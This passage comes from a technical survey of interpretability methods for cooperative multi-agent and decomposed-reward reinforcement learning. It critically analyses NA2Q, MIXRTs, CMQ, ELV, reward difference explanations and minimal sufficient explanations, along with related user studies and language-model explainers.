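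The observer sees a curve of $\alpha_i f_i(Q_i)$ for each agent and a heatmap for each pair of agents. The designers stop at pairs because larger groups are hard to plot, but even with this limit, a team of ten has 55 terms.

NA2Q removes one obstacle to reading QMIX, the arbitrary scale of the utilities. It displays each agent's contribution as $\alpha_i f_i(Q_i)$, which is in units of team value and stays the same if the utility $Q_i$ is rescaled and the shape function $f_i$ compensates.

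However, NA2Q can't represent more than QMIX can. To satisfy IGM, its shape functions have only non-negative weights, so every term follows QMIX's rule and even the pair terms can't reproduce Table B.

### Moving value between single agents and pairs

Suppose NA2Q learns Table A, where each agent adds its own points regardless of what the other does. All three splits below reproduce the four payoffs and obey the non-negative rule. The numbers already include the attention weights, and each agent's own term is 0 when it plays B.

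| | Single-agent terms only | Mixed | Pair term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent 1's term for A** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2's term for A** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Pair term at AA** | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| **Pair term at AB** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Pair term at BA** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Pair term at BB** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader of the right-hand column would conclude that the agents achieve nothing alone and 7 points together, while the left-hand column shows no teamwork, yet the training error is zero in every case. In a game with two agents and two actions, an agent's own term can be any amount from zero up to that agent's smallest swap effect, and the pair term makes up the rest. In longer games the attention weights vary with the situation, which limits how amounts can shift between the terms but does not favour the left-hand column.

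*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in additive models generally. Their remedy keeps in the pair term only what no function of a single input can represent. It does this with a *centring rule*, which requires each single-agent term to average zero and the pair term to average zero over one agent's input for every value of the other's. With uniform play, the rule turns all three columns above into the same split, in which the bias is 6.5, agent 1's A adds 1.5 points, agent 2's A adds 2, and the pair term is 0 everywhere.

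NA2Q has no such rule. Its training loss is the usual squared error on the team value plus terms for a separate display of the agents' observations. Liu and colleagues mention pureGAM, an additive model with extra constraints, but don't adopt them.

Adding the centring rule during training wouldn't work either, at least if the two agents' utilities vary independently. A pair term that never falls when $Q_1$ rises, yet averages zero at every value of $Q_1$, can't rise with $Q_1$ anywhere, because that would raise the average. The same applies to $Q_2$, so the term would have to be zero everywhere. A designer would need to redistribute the effects after training, as Lengerich and colleagues did with additive models trained on several datasets. They found large differences, and some contradictions, between the effects before and after.

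Centring produces a unique answer, but the answer depends on the data. In the acting game, the team gets a reward of 10 only if both agents act. If each agent acts half the time, the centred split of that reward is 2.5 for the bias, 2.5 for each agent and 2.5 for the pair. If each acts 90% of the time, the split is 8.1 for the bias, 0.9 for each agent and 0.1 for the pair. The pair term is then close to zero, even though neither agent can get any reward alone. This is why Lengerich and colleagues want the data distribution specified before anyone interprets the parts.

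An observer can avoid the choice of split by calculating something that every split agrees on. One such quantity is the swap effect. For NA2Q, the observer adds up the changes in all the terms that involve the agent, and in Table A this gives 3 for agent 1 in every column. Another is the interaction between two agents' choices:

$$Q_{tot}(A,A)-Q_{tot}(A,B)-Q_{tot}(B,A)+Q_{tot}(B,B)$$

This is 0 for Table A, which is correct because that table has no teamwork. It is 10 for the acting game, with "act" as A and "wait" as B.

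### The evidence for NA2Q's display

Liu and colleagues tested NA2Q on two foraging tasks and 12 StarCraft scenarios, with five runs on each. It learned the foraging tasks in fewer steps than QMIX and had the best or nearly the best win rate on almost every StarCraft scenario, with the clearest lead on the hardest ones. Removing the attention mechanism lowered win rates, while adding terms for pairs and then triples of agents raised them. The pair terms evidently help the team learn, but a term can help fit the team value even if the share assigned to it is arbitrary.

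The evidence on the display comes mainly from selected scenes. In a foraging scene, agents 1 and 2 had credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while their pair had 0.10. The designers call 0.10 high and infer that the two agents had learned to cooperate. If these credits are the attention weights, which sum to 1, then 0.10 is average for a four-agent team, which has ten terms, and below average for a three-agent team, which has six. A weight is also hard to interpret without the output of the function it multiplies.

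In a StarCraft battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, an agent that ran away from its teammates had a lower contribution than they did. In another scene, agent 2 was kiting the enemy and had a contribution of 1.089, which the designers attribute to the importance of kiting. Yet over many games most of agent 2's contributions were negative, and the designers suggest this was because kiting led to its early death. Both explanations may be right, but if kiting can explain both positive and negative contributions, the scenes hardly test whether the display is accurate.

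Liu and colleagues also trained ten models from different random seeds and found similar curves, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This is useful evidence of stability, but agreement between seeds doesn't show which split is right, and the same is true for utilities. The non-negative weights guaranteed the curves' upward slope, which the designers report "as expected".

NA2Q also displays a mask over each agent's observation, supposedly showing where the agent is looking. A separate network produces the mask, and its loss favours small masks that still allow the observation to be reconstructed. The agent's utility network receives the unmasked observation. A highlighted patch of food therefore helps to reconstruct the observation, but it may not have determined the agent's action.

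### MIXRTs: decision trees and one weight per agent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, replaced the neural networks with *soft decision trees*. An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at every branch. A soft tree assigns a probability to each direction, calculated from a weighted sum of all the inputs, so training can adjust it gradually. The trees here are also recurrent, which means that they carry information from one step to the next. Further trees compute one positive weight per agent, and the team value is

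$$Q_{tot}=\sum_i W_i Q_i,\qquad \sum_i W_i=1$$

The observer sees the trees' branches, the importance of each input, and the weights $W_i$. A single branch can be informative. In a battle between two groups of three Marines, one branch put large weights on an enemy's relative position, whether that enemy was visible, and the agent's own health. High values led towards attacking that enemy, and low values towards moving west. But each agent's utility combines 32 trees, and a tree with three levels of branches has seven branches, so the full calculation has 224, each weighing every input.

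Liu and colleagues claim that an agent with a larger weight generally contributes more. Table A shows that this does not hold in general. Weights of 0.5 each reproduce all the payoffs when the utilities of A and B are 10 and 4 for agent 1 and 10 and 2 for agent 2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 also reproduce them, with utilities of 6.25 and 2.5 for agent 1 and 25 and 5 for agent 2. Reversing those weights would work too if the utilities were rescaled to match. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules out rescaling one agent alone, but still allows several agents to be rescaled together.

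Liu and colleagues prove that the formula satisfies IGM by treating the weights as fixed while the utilities change, but in their design each weight depends on the utilities as well as the state. Suppose that agent 2's utility is 10, and that raising agent 1's utility from 0 to 2 also raises agent 1's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers agent 2's from 0.9 to 0.5. The team value then falls from 9 to 6. The proof doesn't rule this out, so an observer who wants a swap effect has to run the mixing trees again instead of multiplying a weight by a utility gap.

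MIXRTs performed about as well as QMIX with roughly half as many parameters. In a task where four or five agents spread out to cover landmarks, its coverage settled at 80% to 90%, while the other methods' results fluctuated. On StarCraft maps, with eight runs each, it performed nearly as well as the best method tested, and it outperformed all the others on the map with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots.

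The designers made one proper test of a display. At each step they ranked an agent's inputs by importance, set some of them to zero, and let the agent choose again. The win rates were:

| Inputs set to zero | 3 Marines against 3 | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 5 Marines against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| **Least important 10%** | 97% | 100% | 42% |
| **Most important 10%** | 64% | 41% | 0% |

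The ranking clearly identifies inputs that the agents need. It is less reliable at identifying inputs they can do without, since the outnumbered Marines lost a third of their win rate without the lowest-ranked tenth of inputs. The test covers only the agents' inputs, not their weights.

For the weights, Liu and colleagues again rely on scenes. Early in one battle, two Zealots that were fighting had weights of 0.233 and 0.226, while one that had left its teammates had 0.163. When one of the fighters died, its weight dropped to the lowest in the team.

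They also ran a user study in which 20 non-experts rated credits from three methods without knowing which was which. The participants looked at 22 frames per method and scored how well the credits fitted the action, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00, and the differences were statistically significant.

The result shows that people find MIXRTs' credits more plausible, but not that the credits are correct, because nobody measured what the units contributed. Viewers who expect fighting units to matter most will approve of a display that gives those units the largest numbers, and they might give a low score to one that correctly credits a decoy. The study also compares MIXRTs' credits with QMIX's utilities, which have no common scale, so QMIX scored low partly because its utilities were read in a way the method doesn't support.

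### CMQ: concepts that a user can switch

*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses an idea from *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then base the final answer on those concepts. A user who spots a wrong concept can correct it and see how the answer changes.

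Their method, CMQ, uses 16 cooperation concepts. For each concept $k$, a network estimates from the state the probability $p_k$ that the concept is active. Two combinations of the agents' utilities, $\tilde Q_k^+$ for active and $\tilde Q_k^-$ for inactive, then give the concept's value:

$$Q_{tot}=f(s)+\sum_k\alpha_k\hat Q_k,\qquad \hat Q_k=p_k\tilde Q_k^{+}+(1-p_k)\tilde Q_k^{-}$$

The concepts do less than this formula suggests. The combinations are weighted sums of the utilities, and the state determines all of their weights, along with every $p_k$ and $\alpha_k$. Collecting the terms for each agent therefore reduces the whole mixer to

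$$Q_{tot}=f(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i(s)\,Q_i$$

In a team of five, 16 concepts are used only to compute a bias and five weights in each state, and many different sets of concepts could produce the same six numbers. The labels "active" and "inactive" are also interchangeable, because swapping them for every concept and replacing each $p_k$ with $1-p_k$ leaves the team value unchanged. The formula for $\lambda_i(s)$ does not constrain the utilities, so the rescaling problem of QMIX remains.

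The meaning of the concepts is also unclear. Ge and colleagues describe them as supervised, but the training loss contains only the error in the team value, so no label specifies that concept 7, for example, should mean "focus fire". They later say that the concepts' structure emerged without supervision.

This undermines the promised intervention. In the designers' example, the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1, and an expert who knows that the concept is active sets the probability to 1. The expert can do this only if the concept has a known meaning. The correction also changes only the mixer's estimate of the team value. Trained agents act without the mixer, so correcting a concept during a game can't change what they do; it could affect their behaviour only through further training. Ge and colleagues report no experiment in which someone corrected a concept and measured the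 result.

The paper presents a heatmap and a cluster plot. In the heatmap, agent 5 has a high contribution early in one battle and a strongly negative one after its health reaches zero. A dead unit can't act in this game, so removing it would change nothing, and its contribution should be 0 from then on. The cluster plot projects the internal codes of three randomly chosen concepts onto two dimensions, where they form separate groups. The separation indicates that the codes differ, but not that each group corresponds to a way of cooperating.

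CMQ's performance results are better supported. Over five runs per map, it clearly outperformed QMIX on the harder StarCraft scenarios, including one in which the agents had to alternate between kiting and attacking. Adding concepts helped slightly in a battle of eight Marines and helped more in a larger battle with mixed units. Since all the concepts reduce to one weight per agent, the extra ones probably help by making those weights easier to learn.

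### ELV: concepts inside each agent

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, moved the concepts from the mixer to the agents. Their method, ELV, was new in September 2026. It keeps the mixer of QMIX or VDN and changes how each utility arises:

$$Q_{tot}=f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad Q_i=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\sum_k(\alpha_{i,k}+\beta_{i,k})\,\mathbf{c}_{i,k}+b$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_{i,k}$ is a list of numbers that encodes agent $i$'s concept $k$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ convert the weighted total into a utility for each action. The weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ is meant to measure how important the concept is by itself, and $\beta_{i,k}$ how important it is in combination with the teammates' concepts. Both weights depend on a summary of the whole team's situation, which another network computes from all the agents' concepts.

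The advantage of this placement over CMQ is that changing a concept changes the agent's utilities, so it can change the action. But the agents now need one another's concepts while they play, and $Q_i$ no longer depends only on agent $i$'s own history. This makes the comparison with QMIX uneven. ELV on top of a QMIX mixer earned higher returns than plain QMIX in foraging, and on two of the hardest StarCraft maps it kept improving after QMIX had levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the concept structure, but access to teammates' information could account for some of it.

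The ambiguity between single and pairwise effects also arises here in a simpler form, because only the sum $\alpha_{i,k}+\beta_{i,k}$ enters the utility. With two concepts, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for $\alpha$ and 0.3 and 0.7 for $\beta$ give the same utilities as setting all four weights to 0.5. An observer would conclude from the first set of weights that one concept matters mainly by itself, and from the second that the concepts don't differ. Sun and colleagues state in their appendix the centring rule that would make single and pairwise effects identifiable, but none of their training losses enforces it. They present the decomposition as a way of thinking about the design. The unchanged QMIX mixer can also still undo any rescaling of the utilities.

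ELV does more than CMQ to tie its concepts to something observable. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct each agent's observation from its concepts. Sun and colleagues then measure how strongly each part of the reconstruction, such as a particular enemy's state, responds to each concept, and match every part to a different concept. The matching procedure forces the concepts to be different, but the measured strengths also form distinct blocks. This is reasonable evidence of what information a concept carries, but not of how the agent uses it, since the decoder plays no part in choosing actions.

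Removing the decoder hurt performance most in the battle of six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. Removing a bonus for exploring unfamiliar concepts left the team stuck on another map, where the full method won over 90% of games. As with NA2Q, these ablations show which parts help the team win.

Sun and colleagues also calculate how much each agent "depends" on each teammate by summing the scores for pairs of concepts and normalizing them. In a battle with three agents, agent 1's dependency started at 0.502 on one teammate and 0.498 on the other. Later, agent 3 chased an enemy while agent 1 supported it from a distance, and agent 1's dependency on agent 3 rose to 0.541. They interpret this as attention to the teammate engaging the key target rather than to the nearest teammate. That is only four percentage points above an even split, and they don't say how often such a shift occurs in other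 scenes.

ELV's structure would allow a direct test. An experimenter could replace agent 3's concepts with those from an earlier moment, keep everything else fixed, and see whether agent 1 changes its action more often than it does after the same change to agent 2's concepts. The published case study reports the dependency scores but does not run this test.

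## What do decomposed rewards show about why an action was chosen?

Decomposed rewards show which kinds of future reward favor the chosen action over a given alternative and which favor the alternative. Unlike the utilities of a VDN team, the estimate for each kind of reward has a correct value that training can find. The comparison can still mislead, because it depends on how the designer divided the reward and which alternative the observer picks, and because some training methods produce values for a policy that the agent doesn't follow.

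### Comparing two actions

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) studied programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning. The programmer labels each reward with a type, and the method explains the learned decisions in terms of those types. A year later, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gave the method the form that later researchers have built on.

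Suppose that an agent in a strategy game can attack or hold its position, and that its designer has split the reward into four components. The learned component values are:

| Component | Attack | Hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enemy damage** | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| **Territory** | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| **Own units** | -7 | -3 | -4 |
| **Time** | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| **Total** | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The agent attacks because attacking has the higher total. The differences for the four components make up the reward difference explanation (RDX). For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, its entry for component $c$ is

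$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative entry is a reason against it. All entries are in units of reward, so they add up to the difference between the totals.

Four entries are easy to read, but some agents have many more. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, which Juozapaitis and colleagues give as an example, learned from over ten types of reward, including net worth, kills and deaths. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens such a list. The first step is to add up everything that counts against the chosen action:

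$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

The positive MSX is the smallest set of components whose advantages outweigh that total:

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

In the example, $d$ is 4 + 1 = 5. Enemy damage alone contributes 6, so it is the whole positive MSX. The agent would still prefer to attack if the advantage in territory disappeared.

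The negative MSX contains the disadvantages that make every member of the positive set necessary. To find it, remove the smallest advantage from the positive set and call the remaining total $v$. Then find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh $v$:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c,\qquad \text{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

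Here $v$ is 0 because the positive set has only one member. Either disadvantage would be enough, and the method selects the larger one, own units. The resulting explanation is that the agent attacks because the extra enemy damage outweighs all the disadvantages, mainly the loss of its own units.

The MSX doesn't always shorten the list. If the advantages were 4 for enemy damage and 3 for territory, the positive set would have to include both to exceed 5. Then $v$ would be 4, and own units alone would not exceed it, so the negative set would have to include time as well. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty when every difference favours the chosen action.

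Erwig and colleagues tested an earlier version, with only the positive set, on a grid where an agent collects fruit and risks lightning. They used nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In the vast majority of comparisons between two actions, a single type was sufficient. In one comparison, moving right needed three fruits, whose advantages came to 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. That margin of 0.02 is small when each fruit is worth 2 points, and an error in the learned values could easily exceed it. The observer should look at the totals as well, because an MSX doesn't display the margin.

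### Why a component value has a correct answer

Under a given policy $\pi$, every component value has to satisfy an equation of its own:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The training data contain $R_c$ separately for each component, and with a discount factor below 1 the equation has exactly one solution.

Moving 4.25 points from the value of territory to the value of enemy damage would leave the total unchanged. But each value has its own training target, unlike the utilities of a VDN team, so further training would correct both.

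Juozapaitis and colleagues took their learning rule from a 2004 method for cooperating agents and put reward types in the place of the agents. Their version, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), first finds the action with the highest total in the next state. It then moves every component towards a target for that one action:

$$a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'),\qquad \text{target for } Q_c(s,a)=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)$$

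They proved that each component value converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rates suitably. The usual proof for Q-learning didn't cover the components, because a component's target can jump whenever the best overall action changes. They showed that after a finite number of updates, the rule starts to pull every component towards its correct value.

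The proof does not extend to neural networks. The researchers tested a network version in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, where they could calculate the true component values. The network's average error fell to nearly zero.

A tie can leave the component values undetermined even when the totals are correct. Suppose the agent will reach a junction where it can collect either 5 points of gold or 5 points of treasure. Both choices are optimal, but the component values of the action that leads there are (5, 0) if the agent's policy is to choose gold and (0, 5) if it is to choose treasure. An observer needs to know how the agent breaks ties to interpret these values.

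### Values for a policy that the agent does not follow

The *hybrid reward architecture* (HRA), a method from 2017 for speeding up learning, also trains one value per component. Each component has its own output, or *head*, in the network, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. But HRA updates each head as if the agent would go on to maximize that component alone:

$$\text{target for } Q_c(s,a)=r_c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$$

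Suppose an agent can take 10 points of gold or 10 points of treasure at a junction, but not both. In HRA, the gold and treasure heads each assign the route to the junction a value of 10, for a total of 20. If another route offers a certain 12 points, the HRA agent still goes to the junction and gets 10. In drQ, both heads' values are based on the same choice at the junction, so the route's total is 10 and the agent takes the 12 points.

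Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this error in Cliffworld. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the game. For every other direction, the treasure head predicted about the same treasure reward as for moving up, and the gold head also predicted a reward for collecting the gold first. The agent could not collect either reward because it chose the wall again at every step.

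The RDX still correctly describes how such an agent chose, since the agent did add up these numbers and take the highest sum. But it fails as a forecast of what the agent will receive, which matters when an observer reads "+10 gold" as gold that the agent is on its way to collect.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the HRA agent learned to crash. Its RDX shortly before one crash showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some penalty components also had large positive values, which must be wrong because those rewards are never positive. The researchers traced these values to small errors that the Adam optimizer introduced early in training and later updates amplified. A single total would have hidden the problem, so checking the sign of every component is a simple test for any decomposed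 agent.

A milder mismatch arises with *SARSA*, a learning rule that uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random exploratory actions. Its component values describe the exploring agent, although designers usually switch exploration off after training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a game built for a user study, in which a tank lost points for attacking friendly objects. Towards the end of training, the tank still explored 10% of the time and sometimes hit friendly objects at random. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly object if it had another option, but its values for friendly damage were often highly negative for attacks on enemies, which the researchers called "paranoia".

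Reducing exploration would not fully solve the problem, because an RDX needs accurate values for actions that the agent normally rejects, and the agent learns those values only by trying them. A rule like drQ lets the agent explore freely while learning the values of the policy it would follow if it did not explore.

### The tallest bar may decide nothing

The choice between two actions depends on how their component values differ, but researchers usually draw the values themselves as bars, which can make the tallest bar look like the main reason for the action. Suppose component 1 has a value of 10 under both actions, while component 2 has a value of 2 under the chosen action and 1 under the alternative. The chosen action's first bar is five times as tall as its second, but the RDX is (0, 1), so component 2 alone determines the choice.

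Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, use both readings side by side. To explain why a robot chose an action, they name the component with the highest value as the one that "contributes the most". To explain why it preferred one action to another, they use the RDX. Their own example shows how these can disagree. A robot arm has to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in an order that depends on colour, and each action means picking at one point in the camera image:

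| Point | Colour value | Shape value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen point, on a blue cube** | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| **Point A, also on a blue cube** | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| **Point B, on a red cube** | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

By the first reading, colour contributed most to the choice. In the comparison with point A, however, colour counts slightly against the chosen point, and shape is decisive in its favour, by 0.09 to 0.02. In the comparison with point B, colour is decisive, by 0.54 to 0.23. The decisive component depends on the alternative, so an observer who asks why a point was chosen needs to say which other point it is being compared with.

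The highest component value shows where most of the agent's expected reward comes from, but it doesn't explain the agent's choice of action if the agent would receive that reward whatever it did.

### Different groupings give different reasons

The component values are unique only once someone has chosen the components. Regrouping them leaves the agent's total values and its behaviour exactly as they were, but it can change the explanation. The three rows below all describe the same decision to attack:

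| How the designer groups the reward | RDX | Positive MSX | Negative MSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original four components** | Enemy damage +6, territory +1, own units -4, time -1 | Enemy damage | Own units |
| **Enemy damage and own units merged into "combat"** | Combat +2, territory +1, time -1 | Combat | Time |
| **Enemy damage split into soldiers, tanks and buildings** | Soldiers +2, tanks +2, buildings +2, territory +1, own units -4, time -1 | Soldiers, tanks and buildings | Own units and time |

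In the second row, the explanation no longer includes the agent's losses, and a minor delay becomes the main disadvantage. In the third row, one reason becomes three. The number of reasons in an MSX therefore depends on the designer's labels as well as the difficulty of the decision. Erwig and colleagues' count of how often one reason was enough would also change if all the fruits shared a single reward type.

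Unlike the arbitrary constants in VDN, the choice of reward components is visible, because the designer writes them down before training and another person can read the list and object to it. Computing the MSX under two or three reasonable groupings of the components is a sensible way to check whether the reason it gives depends on the grouping. Merging components needs no retraining, since the value of a merged component is the sum of the values of its parts.

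Finer groupings can lead to discoveries. The reward in Lunar Lander includes a *shaping* reward, which designers add to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided it into four parts: the lander's angle, leg contact, distance from the landing pad, and speed. They were surprised that these parts governed almost all of the agent's decisions. Near the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the MSX consisted mainly of speed and distance.

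They take this as a warning, since engineers want the agent to pursue the true reward. It is a good reason to look further, but shaping can also lead an agent to the same landings that receive the true reward. An engineer could sum the RDX without the shaping components and check whether the same action still scores higher.

Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they would find meaningful and splitting the reward accordingly. That could make the bars easier to understand, provided the reward function contains those terms.

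### When a reward is due and what it depends on

A component value adds up all the future rewards of one kind, so it doesn't show when they will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down is worth 3.52 and flying up 3.26. Split by step, starting with the immediate reward, the two values are:

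| Direction | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead | 4 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Down (coins)** | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| **Up (treasure)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. An RDX would list +3.52 for coins and -3.26 for treasure, and the positive MSX would be coins. Both explanations are correct, but a reader might wrongly conclude from them that coins are worth more to the drone than treasure.

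Towers and colleagues change the network so that it predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards. The loss compares each prediction with the matching prediction one step later. As with reward components, each part has its own signal in the data, so the split is unique for a given policy. They retrained existing Atari agents this way with little effect on scores, though training ran at about 10% fewer steps per second than for the ordinary agent.

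In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward forecasts for firing and waiting differed by a spike in one direction and then a spike in the other, after which they were the same. Towers and colleagues infer that waiting would only delay the reward, because the agent would probably fire a moment later. A component bar for hits would show a small advantage for firing, but not whether that advantage came from an earlier hit or a slightly more likely one. They leave decomposing rewards by both time and component to future work.

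Component values also don't show what in the situation they depend on. A high value for enemy damage might reflect a weak enemy nearby or the agent's own good health. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to supply this information during training. Their network encodes the state as a set of factors, and a separate mask for each reward component selects the factors that this component may use. Three requirements shape the masks:

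- *Sufficiency*: the selected factors must contain enough information to predict the component's reward, or its value.
- *Sparseness*: they should contain as little else about the state as possible.
- *Orthogonality*: the factors for one component should carry little or no information about another component's reward.

In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the agent earns points for hitting the gopher and for filling holes, so the masks should separate what matters for each. The network also has to ignore changes to parts of the picture that don't affect the game, such as the scoreboard, although a person may first have to identify those parts.

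Each head receives only its selected factors, so the mask shows what the head can use. Lu and colleagues contrast this with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a trained network. They cite an experiment on Breakout in which highlighting around a tunnel through the bricks suggested that the agent was aiming for the tunnel. When the experimenters mirrored the bricks, the highlighting disappeared.

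The third requirement pushes the factors to stay separate, which could hide a link when one feature matters to two components. An enemy's position, for example, affects both the damage the agent can do and the damage it may suffer. The method also works best when the component rewards are known. Its reward model can learn a split from the total reward alone, but the split is then ambiguous, as in VDN. The researchers report results for learning to act only when the component rewards are known.

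The 2022 edition of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes a third addition, tracing each component value to the training experiences that influenced it most. An engineer who found a false value could then see which experiences to remove.

### What people learned from the bars

Two sets of experiments have tested reward bars on people. Both concern single agents, so neither shows whether people can understand a decomposed team.

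Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people with no background in AI, mostly students, for two-hour laboratory sessions. Participants watched the tank make 14 decisions. Before each decision, they predicted which of four objects the tank would attack, and then they saw its choice. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars for every action, or both. The bars covered six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of towns or cities. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and a researcher scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

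Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw only one of the displays did not. Across all groups, participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086).

Only eight participants noticed that the agent expected friendly damage without good reason, and all eight had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a future map with only friendly forts to attack. This shows that non-experts can use the bars to find a real flaw in an agent's values, although more than 50 others saw the bars and did not report it.

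Predictions improved much less. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't rise over the session in any group. At one decision, everyone who saw only reward bars guessed wrong. The tank's own health mattered there, and none of the six reward types showed it. At three other decisions, participants with both displays did worst and those with neither did best, apparently because a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" was correct. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

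Describing an agent and predicting its actions are evidently different skills. The bars made people better at describing the agent, but people saw the bars for each decision only after it was over. To predict an action, they had to apply what they had learned to a new situation.

Septon and colleagues tested whether people could tell which rewards an agent gives the most weight. They recruited 164 people online for each of two studies. The first used a driving game with four agents and had 127 participants after screening. The second used Pacman with three agents and had 159. The researchers gave the agents different priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, and participants ranked these priorities in pairs.

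Each participant saw either typical moments from an agent's play or moments that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had picked as important. Half of the conditions presented these as short videos, and the other half as still images with reward bars. Participants with bars gave more correct answers than those without in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. In two cases where an agent's priorities were close together, the success rates were:

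| What participants saw | Driving agent that valued speed slightly above changing lanes | Pacman agent that valued blue ghosts slightly above normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical moments, video** | 18% | 12% |
| **Important moments, video** | 26% | 30% |
| **Typical moments, bars** | 44% | 20% |
| **Important moments, bars** | 55% | 31% |

Even with the bars, about half the participants or more failed in these harder cases. The bars led to better answers than the videos did, but not to more confidence or satisfaction, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to test whether they understand the agent.

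The design favoured the bars in several ways. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well, because the bars show almost exactly what participants had to rank. In Pacman, the answer key came partly from the same values, since the researchers determined each agent's priorities by watching its actions and $Q$-values over several games. Participants who were given the bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos, so the format differed as well as the information.

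The studies also don't test whether people can explain a particular choice. In Pacman, participants saw bars only for the action the agent took, so they could not compare it with another action, as an RDX does. The maze is full of normal pills, so the bar for them may be tall in every direction and not explain why the agent chose one. The agents used HRA, with each head updated separately. Septon and colleagues write that the values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. The agents do use these values to choose actions, but the researchers did not check whether the agents then collected the rewards that the bars predicted.

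### Language models that write or present the split

Bar charts may be hard to read for people who don't know the method, and they don't allow follow-up questions. In their robot study, Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the task, the component values of three actions and the RDX, and let a user ask about the choice. When asked why the robot preferred the blue cube to the red one, ChatGPT replied that the blue cube's better colour value outweighed the red cube's better shape value, which matches the numbers it was given.

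The same prompt also shows a weakness of this arrangement. It lists the shape difference between the chosen point and point A as -0.09, although the component values a few lines earlier make it +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen point would be worse than point A in both components and could not have been chosen. The error is left uncorrected in the published dialogue. A program can calculate the differences and check that they add up to the difference in totals before a language model puts them into words.

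*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the decomposition as well. The system has five models. A coordinator interprets the user's question and picks an explanation tool. If the question concerns expected rewards, a coder receives the code of the original reward function, identifies its meaningful parts, and rewrites it to return one reward for each. An evaluator checks the new code, a debugger helps repair it if it fails, and an explainer describes the resulting charts in terms of the user's field.

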